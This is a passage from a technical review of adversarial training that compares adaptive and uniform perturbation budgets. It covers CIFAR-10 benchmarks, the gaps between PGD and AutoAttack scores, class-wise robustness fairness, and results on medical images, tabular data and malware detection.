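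Changing α, which controls how strongly the budgets vary, helps show where the gain comes from. All but the first two rows include the early phase of 80 epochs at 4/255.

| Training, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform 8/255 | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| α = 0.58, no early phase | 58.71% | 53.87% |
| α = 0.10 | 56.25% | 51.67% |
| α = 0.30 | 57.80% | 52.58% |
| α = 0.58 | 59.18% | 54.16% |
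| α = 0.85 | 59.39% | 54.02% |
| α = 1.2 | 59.69% | 53.50% |

At α = 0.10, the budgets are almost uniform after the early phase, and the model is no more robust to AutoAttack than the baseline. The early phase raises clean accuracy, but the gain in robustness comes from the larger budgets. Above α = 0.58, accuracy against PGD keeps rising while accuracy against AutoAttack falls, so anyone tuning the method with PGD alone would make the budgets too large.

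Fakorede and colleagues chose α partly by its AutoAttack score, so the reported score overstates the method's robustness. The effect must be small, since α = 0.70 gives 54.14%.

Larger budgets might still help just as much if every image had the same one, though the closest evidence suggests otherwise. In the ReBAT results described earlier, raising the uniform budget to 10/255 late in training added only 0.19 points against AutoAttack. But ReBAT is a different method, and its baseline was already well tuned.

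Adaptive budgets have almost no advantage over better uniform methods. Against AutoAttack, AWP at a uniform budget is 0.24 points behind margin-weighted training, a gap within the spread between runs. Better training practice had already gained far more than adaptive budgets add. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% robust accuracy for a uniform-budget model by Rice and colleagues, more than nine points above Mądry and colleagues' model.

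The two approaches seem to work together. Adding margin-weighted budgets to AWP raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 53.92% to 56.02%, and clean accuracy from 85.36% to 87.61%. The early phase at 4/255 probably caused the clean gain, as it did without AWP. Fakorede and colleagues don't report AWP with the early phase alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the margin-weighted budgets. Even so, this is the best evidence that adaptive budgets can add robustness to a strong uniform method.

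### A gain against one loss

Distribution-aware dynamic guidance, the one-step method of Zhao and colleagues, has one of the largest gaps between PGD and AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, with TDAT as the method they built on:

| Method | Training budget | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Uniform | 48.51% | 47.37% | 44.54% |
| TDAT | Uniform | 55.41% | 49.99% | 48.06% |
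| FGSM-PGK | Uniform | 55.36% | 50.90% | 48.94% |
| Dynamic guidance | Adaptive | 59.33% | 49.86% | 48.08% |

The new method leads TDAT by almost four points against PGD but by only 0.02 points against AutoAttack, where FGSM-PGK, another one-step method, has higher accuracy than both. The number of attack steps makes little difference. With the cross-entropy loss, the new method's accuracy is 60.44% against ten steps of PGD, 59.33% against fifty and 59.48% against Auto-PGD. It drops by ten points when the attack uses the C&W loss instead.

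Results on CIFAR-100 are similar. Dynamic guidance is more accurate than TDAT against fifty-step PGD (33.79% versus 33.06%) but less accurate against AutoAttack (26.54% versus 26.61%).

Zhao and colleagues describe PGD as pushing an image towards any wrong class and C&W as targeting the easiest one. They suggest that sharper class boundaries make PGD attacks harder but can make a particular class easier to reach. This fits the gradient formula above. Their label adjustment, which pushes the model away from the most likely wrong class whenever it misclassifies a perturbed image, probably contributes too. As they increased this push from zero to 1.4 times its normal size, accuracy against PGD rose from 58.77% to 60.65%, while accuracy against C&W fell from 51.02% to 50.02%.

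The gains from adaptive budgets are similarly uneven across attacks. Including these budgets raised accuracy against Auto-PGD by 2.02 points, from 57.46% to 59.48%, but accuracy against C&W by only 0.28 points. Zhao and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the version without adaptive budgets. Their evidence supports the roughly one-point gain in clean accuracy described earlier, but hardly any gain in robustness.

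### The missing test of customized adversarial training

Customized adversarial training adapts both the budget and the label. Cheng and colleagues published it in 2020 and again in 2022, both times without an AutoAttack result, although AutoAttack was available by 2022. The scores they do report give several reasons to doubt its gains.

One is that accuracy depends on the attack's loss. Even when both attacks had 1,000 steps and 20 random restarts, their VGG-16 reached 75.17% accuracy against PGD but only 50.08% against C&W. The uniform baseline had similar accuracy against both, with 36.36% against 100-step PGD and 37.89% against C&W.

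On a wide network, Cheng and colleagues added a term much like the C&W loss to the training objective, and accuracy against C&W rose from 61.88% to 71.67%. The model may have become more robust, or it may have learned to resist this particular loss as well, and distinguishing the two would require testing with a different attack.

Accuracy also barely falls as the test budget grows. Cheng and colleagues tested budgets up to 0.07, about 18/255, and describe the curve as "quite flat". Real robustness should decline steadily, because a larger budget allows more ways to fool the model, so a flat curve suggests that the attack has stopped finding them.

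Cheng and colleagues use a transfer test to argue that gradients are not the problem. They generated perturbations on a normally trained network and applied them to their own. Their VGG-16 classified 86.58% of the perturbed images correctly, which is higher than its listed clean accuracy of 85.44%, so the two figures probably come from different models. The test is also easy, as even the uniform baseline classified 79.13% correctly.

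Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered one published result for bilateral adversarial training, which also alters the labels, from 66.9% to 26.93%. Customized training's 71% may not fall as far, but the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests reached only 59.53%, even with extra data. The claimed robustness is best disregarded until someone tests it with AutoAttack.

### Methods that aim for clean accuracy

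Data-adaptive and friendly training are meant to raise accuracy on clean images while keeping robustness roughly the same. Yang and Xu tested both on a ResNet-18 using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.66% | 47.83% | 43.66% |
| Friendly | 88.26% | 46.52% | 43.28% |
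| Data-adaptive | 88.31% | 48.89% | 44.32% |
| TRADES | 81.98% | 53.70% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, data-adaptive | 83.55% | 54.57% | 49.83% |

Data-adaptive training gains 3.65 points of clean accuracy without losing accuracy against AutoAttack. With TRADES, the gain is smaller, but there is also no loss of robustness. These results are good evidence for the method's main claim.

The gain of 0.66 points in robustness is less convincing. A figure in the same paper gives the standard model's accuracy against PGD as 49.03% instead of 47.83%, a difference larger than the gain. The baseline is also weak, since Fakorede and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 47.95% accuracy against AutoAttack with similar clean accuracy. The gain might be smaller over a stronger baseline. Yang and Xu give no AutoAttack result for the version with a cap of 10/255, which had 51.72% accuracy against PGD, higher than the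 data-adaptive model in the second-to-last comparison above.

On SVHN, data-adaptive training raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 51.09% to 52.33%. Small differences on this dataset deserve caution, because AutoAttack should be a harder test than C&W, yet friendly training scored higher against AutoAttack (50.63%) than against C&W (49.73%).

IAAT is harder to judge because Balaji and colleagues published it before AutoAttack existed, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Fakorede and colleagues give an AutoAttack score for it. It doesn't change labels or weight the loss, so it lacks the features that probably made PGD overestimate the robustness of other methods. But it fits the budget to the current boundary and leaves misclassified images unattacked, as does MMA training, which lost the most among the adaptive methods with AutoAttack results.

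IAAT's weaker results against transferred perturbations, described earlier, add to the doubt. The gain in clean accuracy is secure because measuring it involves no attack, but the accompanying loss of robustness could be larger than the loss measured with PGD.

### Accuracy at other test budgets

Testing at a single ε can miss a loss of protection at another. On ImageNet, IAAT did better than uniform training at 4/255 but worse at 16/255.

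Margin-weighted training shows no such exchange. Fakorede and colleagues tested the wide CIFAR-10 network with twenty-step PGD at four budgets:

| Test budget | Uniform | Margin-weighted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 64.49% | 67.12% | 2.63 points |
| 8/255 | 56.12% | 59.18% | 3.06 points |
| 10/255 | 49.58% | 52.08% | 2.50 points |
| 12/255 | 45.29% | 48.81% | 3.52 points |

The gain is similar throughout, although the method gives vulnerable images budgets as low as 4.6/255 in training. This may be partly because it gives most other images budgets above 8/255. The AutoAttack results cover only 8/255, where the gain was about a quarter smaller than under PGD. The difference between the two attacks could be larger at 12/255.

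## Which classes and examples pay for a uniform budget

Adversarial training at a uniform budget reduces accuracy much more for some classes than for others. On CIFAR-10, birds, cats, deer and dogs account for about 70% of the lost clean accuracy, and they are also the least protected. Averages hide this difference, and they can also hide losses among a recommender system's unaffected users. Researchers agree on the pattern but disagree about whether to remedy it by giving weak classes larger or smaller budgets.

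### Accuracy class by class

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the same network trained on CIFAR-10 normally and with PGD at 8/255. Every class has the same number of images. The last column gives accuracy against twenty-step PGD at 8/255. After normal training, this accuracy was zero in every class.

| Class | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss | PGD, adversarial training |
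|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 7.7 | 55.1% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 16.9 | 31.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 7.5 | 48.5% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 4.6 | 53.0% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 5.2 | 57.7% |

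Cats lose eight times as much clean accuracy as ships. Cats were already the weakest class after normal training, but adversarial training widens the gap between the best and worst classes from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

The pattern extends beyond this network. On a wider one, the same four animals account for two thirds of the accuracy loss. On SVHN, the digits 3 and 8 have the lowest clean accuracy after normal training and lose the most accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which doesn't train on attacked images, is also weak on cats and dogs.

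### Why the harder class loses more

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two equally common classes. Each has Gaussian noise around its centre, but one is more spread out, so even the best linear classifier makes more mistakes on it. An attacker who can shift every point by ε in effect moves each centre ε towards the other. The best boundary under attack is therefore the same as the best boundary without an attack for these closer centres, and Xu and colleagues prove that it lies nearer to the harder class.

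Suppose the data have one dimension. The easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold for each pair of training budgets gives these clean accuracies:

| Budget, easy class | Budget, hard class | Threshold | Easy class | Hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.34 | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 97.2% | 85.1% |
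| 0.5 | 1 | −0.18 | 96.5% | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 97.6% | 84.4% |

A uniform budget of 0.5 lowers average accuracy by only 0.3 points, but accuracy falls 2.8 points on the hard class and rises 2.1 points on the easy class. The boundary moves away from the class whose density falls faster, as in the example from Morris and colleagues.

Every class loses clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 results. Xu and colleagues account for this in their two-class model by adding many weak features that the attacker can reverse within the budget. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the harder class still loses more.

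Zhou, Yang and Wu prove in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* that, unless the classes differ too much in spread, raising only the hard class's budget reduces its clean and robust errors and increases those of the easy class. The last two rows of the table illustrate this theorem, with the doubled budget recovering 1.1 of the 2.8 points. The theory in *DAFA* (2024) also supports a larger budget for the harder class.

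### Examples that training leaves exposed

Adversarial training also treats individual images unequally. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, argue that adversarial training lowers the total loss by "sacrificing a considerable proportion of training samples". They measure an image's vulnerability by how much an attack raises its loss. If an attack raises the loss of two images by 0.5 each, training can lower the total by changing these increases to 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves the second image more vulnerable.

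After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an attack raised the loss by 1 or more on 12.38% of training images. A rise of 1 would cut the probability of the correct class from 80% to 29%. On another 12.14%, the attack didn't raise the loss at all. Both groups had grown during training.

The 12.38% is the share that ended up highly vulnerable. They give no figure for the share that became more vulnerable. Some increase in vulnerability is also unavoidable. An untrained network is useless, but an attack can hardly raise its loss because it gives nearly the same output for every image.

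The later version of the work, *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025), also reports each image's margin along the direction PGD found. PGD fooled the model within the budget on about 20% of training images, while about half withstood a perturbation twice as large. For 14%, no perturbation in that direction changed the model's answer, even when it made the image unrecognisable to people. A new attack at the larger budget would probably fool the model on more images, because it could search other directions.

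Li and Spratling conclude that images that are hard to attack have already had too much robust training and shouldn't get larger budgets. Their method, ISEAT, keeps the budget uniform and penalises changes in the model's scores, most heavily for the most vulnerable images. On a WideResNet-34-10, it raised accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 from 53.42% to 56.54% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at about 86%.

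They call the opposite strategy "fundamentally defective", which is too strong. Margin-weighted training follows that strategy, and with AWP, which ISEAT also uses, it reached 56.02% on the same type of network. The two opposite treatments are therefore almost equally robust.

### Larger or smaller budgets for weak classes

Fair robust learning (FRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, is meant to give larger budgets to classes with a high boundary error. This is the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes them. The rule is

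$$\epsilon_k \leftarrow \epsilon_k\,\exp\big(\alpha\,(B_k-\tau)\big)$$

where B_k is the boundary error of class k, τ is a tolerance of 5% or 7%, and no budget may exceed 16/255. As printed, the rule would keep raising every class's budget, because even cars have a boundary error of 28%. The corresponding rule for class weights first subtracts the average boundary error, and this one presumably should too. Deer would then get the largest budgets, since their boundary error is 54%, followed by cats and birds.

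Wei and colleagues do the reverse in *CFA* (2023). They set each class's budget from t_k, its robust accuracy on the training images:

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\epsilon$$

If λ is 0.5 and ε is 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy gets a budget of 6.4/255 and one with 80% gets 10.4/255. The circularity objection also applies here, because a class the model has learned badly gets milder attacks.

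*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses smaller perturbations for classes that are easy to attack. Its method, BAT, stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies an image, and trains on both the last correctly classified version and the first misclassified one. The model misclassifies attacked images as some classes much more often than others, and these tend to be the weak classes. To counter this second imbalance, BAT adds a penalty that pushes the model's output on both versions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

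The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, and the attack is twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The first four rows come from Xu and colleagues and the rest from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Budgets for weak classes | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Uniform | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| FRL, class weights | Uniform | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
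| FRL, class budgets | Larger | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | Larger | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| PGD training | Uniform | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | Uniform | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| FRL, both, τ = 5% | Larger | 85.2% | 73.1% | 46.5% | 19.4% |
| FRL, both, τ = 7% | Larger | 84.9% | 72.5% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| Friendly training | Smaller | 87.5% | 72.2% | 48.5% | 16.8% |
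| BAT | Smaller | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

FRL raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 7.2 points with class-specific budgets, but by 9.4 points with class weights and a uniform budget. Every version of FRL also gives extra weight to clean errors in weak classes, so the large gains in worst-class clean accuracy aren't evidence for larger budgets. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment that raised the budget for deer alone, to as much as 2.5 times the usual size. The boundary error for deer fell, and the clean error for deer did not rise.

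FRL's gain in robustness was smaller when Sun and colleagues ran it. With a tolerance of 5%, its combined method raised the worst class's accuracy by 13.2 points in the original paper but by only 0.6 points in their runs. Results for a single class are noisier than averages across classes, so *DAFA* averages its results over the last five epochs of three separate runs.

BAT has the best robust accuracy in the second group, but its penalty makes the model's output scores more alike, which can weaken PGD as an attack. Without the penalty, the worst class had 26.1% accuracy against PGD, the same as with TRADES, which BAT builds on. That class's clean accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 63.7% with TRADES. Smaller perturbations therefore seem to help the worst class mainly on clean images. Friendly training, which also stops attacks early, raises the worst class's clean accuracy by 3.6 points but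 lowers its robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

The theory supports larger budgets because it assumes the best possible classifier, so changing a budget only moves the decision boundary. A larger budget for cats pushes the boundary into the dog region, which protects cats but causes more errors on dogs. A real network may be unable to fit strongly perturbed cats at all, in which case the larger budget only makes training harder. CIFAR-10's weak classes also border on each other, so improving accuracy on cats may reduce it on another weak class.

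An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that these neighbours matter a lot. When they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs from the dataset, the worst remaining class had 50.7% accuracy against attack. When they instead removed cars, frogs, ships and trucks, the figure was 19.5%, barely higher than with all ten classes.

### Perturbations that lower the loss

Zhou and colleagues' method, CAAT, goes further than shrinking budgets to zero. It perturbs some images in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes them easier to classify. In the two-class model, doing this to the easy class moves its centre away from the boundary and leaves more room for the hard class. Doing it to mislabelled images makes the wrong labels easier to fit, which reduces their influence on the model.

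A small second network weights the harder and easier versions of each image, using information such as the image's loss and margin. It learns from 300 correctly labelled images per class. Hard classes get a higher proportion of loss-raising perturbations. In one version, the budgets also follow FRL's class rule.

That version had 86.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on the worst class. Its reported accuracy under attack is 70.7% on average and 55.6% on the worst class, compared with 43.6% and 17.3% for PGD training. These robust figures are hard to believe because the average, from a small network attacked with ten-step PGD, is close to the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached against AutoAttack with a very large network and generated images.

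An ablation shows that the unusual scores come from the direction of the perturbations, not from the budgets:

| Directions | Budgets | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising only | Uniform | 84.0% | 42.4% |
| Loss-raising only | Varied | 83.9% | 48.1% |
| Both | Uniform | 85.1% | 71.3% |
| Both | Varied | 86.1% | 70.7% |

Varying the budgets adds 5.7 points of robust accuracy when all perturbations raise the loss, but none when CAAT also uses perturbations that lower it. Adding the loss-lowering perturbations gains almost 29 points, but without an AutoAttack result this is weak evidence of real robustness.

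### Do strong classes pay for the gains?

Sun and colleagues say that FRL helps weak classes by making strong ones worse. Their clean-accuracy figures support this. With a tolerance of 7%, the worst class gained at least 3.9 points while the average over ten classes fell by 1.67. The other nine classes must have lost at least 20 points in total, or more than two points each on average.

The claim is weaker for robust accuracy. They write that FRL's average robust error rose by 1.64 points at this setting, but their table shows that it fell by 1.64 points. With a 5% tolerance, average robust accuracy did fall, by 0.65 points. In the original results, FRL's class budgets raised average robust accuracy by 4.5 points, so the weakest class improved without a loss of overall robustness.

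Strong classes don't have to lose much clean accuracy either. BAT raised the worst class's clean accuracy by 5.5 points and the average by 0.5, so strong classes couldn't have lost much unless other weak classes also gained a lot.

### Worst-class robustness in recent work

The weakest classes remain very weak on harder datasets. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that a TRADES model with the class budgets of Wei and colleagues had 24.56% average robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 but 2% in its worst class, apparently against AutoAttack, the paper's main test. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so 2% is two images. Sun and colleagues also found 2% robust accuracy in the worst class for ordinary PGD training, but against the weaker PGD attack.

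Later methods rely less on budgets. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticizes most earlier methods for choosing class weights by rules of thumb, and learns the weights together with the model. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses softened labels. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the disparity in trained models without retraining them or running attacks.

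## Evidence from medical images, tables, text, graphs and language models

Outside everyday photographs, researchers have tested per-example budgets mainly on medical images, with mixed results. Studies of tables, text and graphs more often vary the budget across the features, words or nodes within each example. On tables, this improves robustness but hardly changes clean accuracy.

### One budget for each medical dataset

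Adversarial training with a small uniform budget can reduce performance only slightly. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports training with a budget of about 0.4/255 on microscope images of tissue. AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.960 to 0.954 for classifying kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 on a second task.

The right perturbation budget varies a lot between datasets. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) use a budget of 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. For X-rays and ultrasound, they looked for the point where an ordinary model's accuracy under attack starts to drop. If the budgets are Euclidean lengths, as seems likely, an evenly spread perturbation would change each pixel by about 2.3 intensity levels in an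 X-ray but only 0.04 in a mammogram.

### Growing a budget until it reaches the boundary

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2020) fits the budget to each image. Every budget starts at one small step, Δ. In each epoch, the algorithm runs 20-step PGD within the image's current budget and updates it:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\epsilon_i+\Delta & \text{if the attack fails}\\ (\epsilon_i+d_i)/2 & \text{if it crosses the boundary at distance } d_i\end{cases}$$

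A binary search between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one gives d_i. If an image has a budget of 6 and the attack crosses the boundary at 4, the budget drops to 5. If the boundary is still at 4 in the next epoch, the budget drops to 4.5. The model trains on both the clean image and the crossing point, or on the clean image alone if the attack fails.

Ma and Liang argue that this reaches an equilibrium. When the balls around images of two classes meet, training on each class moves the boundary towards the other. In the four-point example, the near points at −0.1 and 0.1 have equal and opposite effects on a boundary at 0, so it stays there. For real images, the argument holds only if the crossing points from both classes have the same distribution along the boundary, which is unlikely when one class is more varied.

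They tested IMA on lung CT images, 200 from patients with COVID-19 and 200 from patients without it. The attack was 100-step PGD with a Euclidean budget:

| Training | Clean | Attack of 1 | Attack of 5 | Attack of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 9.98% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform budget of 10 | 93.50% | 92.25% | 83.50% | 53.50% |
| Uniform budget of 20 | 95.25% | 25.50% | 21.50% | 22.50% |
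| MMA training | 89.00% | 88.50% | 80.00% | 57.50% |
| IMA | 91.25% | 90.25% | 83.25% | 57.00% |

A uniform budget of 10 gives higher clean accuracy than IMA and about the same protection up to an attack of 5. The difference in clean accuracy is nine images, which could be chance, but these results show no sign that adaptive budgets recover accuracy. Adaptive budgets do remove the need to find the right uniform budget first, which matters because a budget of 20 fails badly. Ma and Liang note that the margins IMA estimated could have been used to choose 10, which is just below most of them.

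PGD must have missed some successful attacks in this experiment, because a TRADES model's accuracy rose from 10.25% against an attack of size 3 to 48.75% against an attack of size 30.

### From classification to segmentation

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, for example to outline the heart in a scan, so an image has no single decision boundary at which to stop raising its budget. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, use a threshold on the loss instead. Their method, adaptive-margin adversarial training (AMAT), raises an image's budget while the loss on its perturbed version stays below the threshold. They set the threshold at either the mean of a well-trained model's losses on clean images or two standard deviations above that mean. Taking the threshold from a well-trained model partly answers the circularity objection.

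If the loss exceeds the threshold, the new budget is the average of the old budget and the length of the perturbation. This formula shrinks budgets in IMA, where the crossing point lies inside the ball. In AMAT, the length is that of the full PGD perturbation, which usually reaches the edge of the ball, so the average equals the old budget. As printed, AMAT's rule increases budgets until the loss exceeds the threshold but seldom reduces them.

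The table compares AMAT with the best score from any uniform budget Ma and Liang tried, which may be a different budget in each column. The Dice index measures overlap between the predicted and true areas, with 1 as a perfect match. The landmark score is the average error in millimetres, so lower is better.

| Task and attack | Ordinary, clean | Uniform, clean | AMAT, clean | Uniform, PGD | AMAT, PGD |
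|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (Dice), 10 | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.915 | 0.587 | 0.759 |
| Hippocampus (Dice), 6 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.595 | 0.675 |
| Prostate (Dice), 20 | 0.742 | 0.664 | 0.834 | 0.461 | 0.757 |
| Skull landmarks (mm), 1 | 1.623 | 1.814 | 1.773 | 2.057 | 2.044 |
| Blood cells (precision), 10 | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.187 | 0.202 |

On clean heart and prostate scans, AMAT scores much higher than ordinary training, but the test sets contain only three heart scans and five prostate scans. The Dice index is an average over images, and an image without the organ scores zero if the model marks a single pixel. If the test scans include images without the organ, marking fewer stray pixels could explain much of the gain. In Ma and Liang's earlier experiments on the same heart dataset, IMA lowered the score on clean scans from 0.800 to 0.754.

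AMAT's reported landmark-detection errors on the 100 test radiographs are 1.773 mm on clean images and 2.044 mm under attack, exactly the same as on the 50 validation radiographs that Ma and Liang used to choose Δ. Two separate sets are unlikely to agree to a thousandth of a millimetre, so the test figures may come from the validation set. Even as reported, AMAT's error on clean images is only about 0.04 mm lower than with a uniform budget.

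### Another team's test on skin images

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, compared AMAT with uniform training on photographs of three kinds of skin lesion. The results are averages over six networks, each tested on 897 images:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.96% | 12.34% |
| Uniform, attacked images only | 69.12% | 62.25% |
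| Uniform, clean and attacked images | 70.19% | 59.80% |
| AMAT | 69.73% | 61.71% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 70.71% | 64.70% |

AMAT and the uniform method in the third row both train on clean and attacked images in equal parts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the budgets. AMAT is about two points more robust and half a point less accurate on clean images. Its gains on clean heart and prostate scans don't carry over to this task.

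Li and colleagues set their own budgets by how much an attack raises each image's loss. Their two-part rule reduces to one line if the first attack uses its whole budget ε:

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\left(2-\frac{\Delta L_i}{\overline{\Delta L}}\right)$$

Here ΔL_i is the rise in the image's loss, and the bar denotes the average over the batch. With ε at 0.3, an image whose loss doesn't rise gets a budget of 0.6, one with an average rise gets 0.3, and one with twice the average rise gets zero. Any larger rise would make the budget negative, so the code presumably sets it to zero.

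Before that correction, the budgets always average ε, which a fair comparison with uniform training requires. But the method also adds a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. In an ablation on two networks, adding this penalty while keeping the budget uniform gave the highest clean accuracy. The method's half-point lead over uniform training in the table is therefore weak evidence that varying the budget helps.

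### Budgets for the columns of a table

In tabular data, each example is a row of measurements such as income, age and savings, and an attacker can change some of these more easily than others. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives each feature its own budget, which is the same for every example.

Points from two classes in a plane illustrate the idea. With a perturbation budget of 0.5 in every direction, the model can protect every point, but the classes are far enough apart vertically to allow a larger budget in that direction. Raising the budget to 0.8 in every direction makes the circles of allowed perturbations around points from different classes overlap horizontally, and clean accuracy falls. An ellipse that extends 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically allows larger vertical perturbations without this overlap.

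For real data, they replace the ordinary limit on a perturbation δ with

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\le\epsilon$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. In a German credit dataset, the size of a loan and its duration have a correlation of 0.62. If both have a standard deviation of 1, raising both by 1 uses 1.11 of the budget, while raising one and lowering the other uses 2.29. The ordinary Euclidean length is 1.41 in both cases. Training therefore concentrates on changes that keep the row realistic.

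The table shows results for the version that takes Σ from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. Erdemir and colleagues matched the average length of the training perturbations between uniform and per-feature training. The last two columns give the share of attacked examples that the model still detected.

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, uniform | Clean, per feature | Detected, uniform | Detected, per feature |
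|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 96.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware | 99.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit risk | 69.7% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Spam on Twitter | 94.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 92.5% |

Per-feature budgets improve detection in every row without consistently changing clean accuracy. The credit figures are weak evidence, because 700 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be about 70% accurate. For spam, the difference in clean accuracy is small, and which method scores higher depends on the table. In another comparison at the same average length, clean accuracy was 87.64% with per-feature training and 86.46% with uniform training.

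Two budgets with the same average perturbation length can still differ in their longest perturbations. In one spam detection test, a model trained with a uniform budget detected 30.5% of attacked examples, and a model trained with per-feature limits detected 61.8%. A third model, trained with perturbations that had to satisfy both limits, detected 47.9%, so nearly half of the improvement came from perturbations longer than the uniform budget allows.

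Setting budgets from knowledge of the attacker helped more than setting them from statistics. The attacks on Windows malware changed only three groups of features. When training perturbed only those groups, the model detected up to 95.8% of attacked files, compared with 88.4% for uniform training at the same length, and clean accuracy was almost equal. Although these budgets vary, they fit the main argument for a uniform budget, which is that the budget should describe what the attacker can do.

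A uniform limit that is too large can reduce clean accuracy on security data. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Magika, a system that identifies file types, from 99% to 97% when training allowed changes to 10 bytes of each file, and to below 90% when it allowed 15.

### Sparing the important pixels

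The budget can also vary by both feature and example. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, set it to zero for the pixels that matter most in each image and to 8/255 for the rest. Their method, SIP-AT, finds the important pixels from human outlines or from the gradients of a robust network. At test time, AutoAttack may change every pixel.

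| Data and network | Clean, uniform | Clean, SIP-AT | AutoAttack at 8/255, uniform | AutoAttack at 8/255, SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% | 82.34% | 28.40% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.85% | 86.07% | 45.52% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.39% | 63.93% | 17.23% | 13.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, human outlines | 34.63% | 52.28% | 4.59% | 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, gradients | 34.63% | 57.21% | 4.59% | 1.64% |

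Clean accuracy rises in every row, but robust accuracy mostly falls where the uniform baseline is reasonably strong. The ResNet-18 baseline in the first row is unusually weak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 had 46.74% accuracy against AutoAttack.

Human outlines cover only the bird, while the gradients also highlight useful background, such as a feeder next to a hummingbird. Protecting the feeder from perturbation helps the model on clean photographs but leaves it easier to fool. Friendly training, which uses no outlines, did slightly better on both measures than SIP-AT with human outlines, at 53.19% and 5.60%.

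A method called PART does the opposite and reduces the budget outside the important regions. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 79.99% clean accuracy and 34.89% accuracy against AutoAttack, close to SIP-AT's results. If opposite choices of pixels give similar results, much of the benefit may come from reducing the total perturbation.

### Words and nodes

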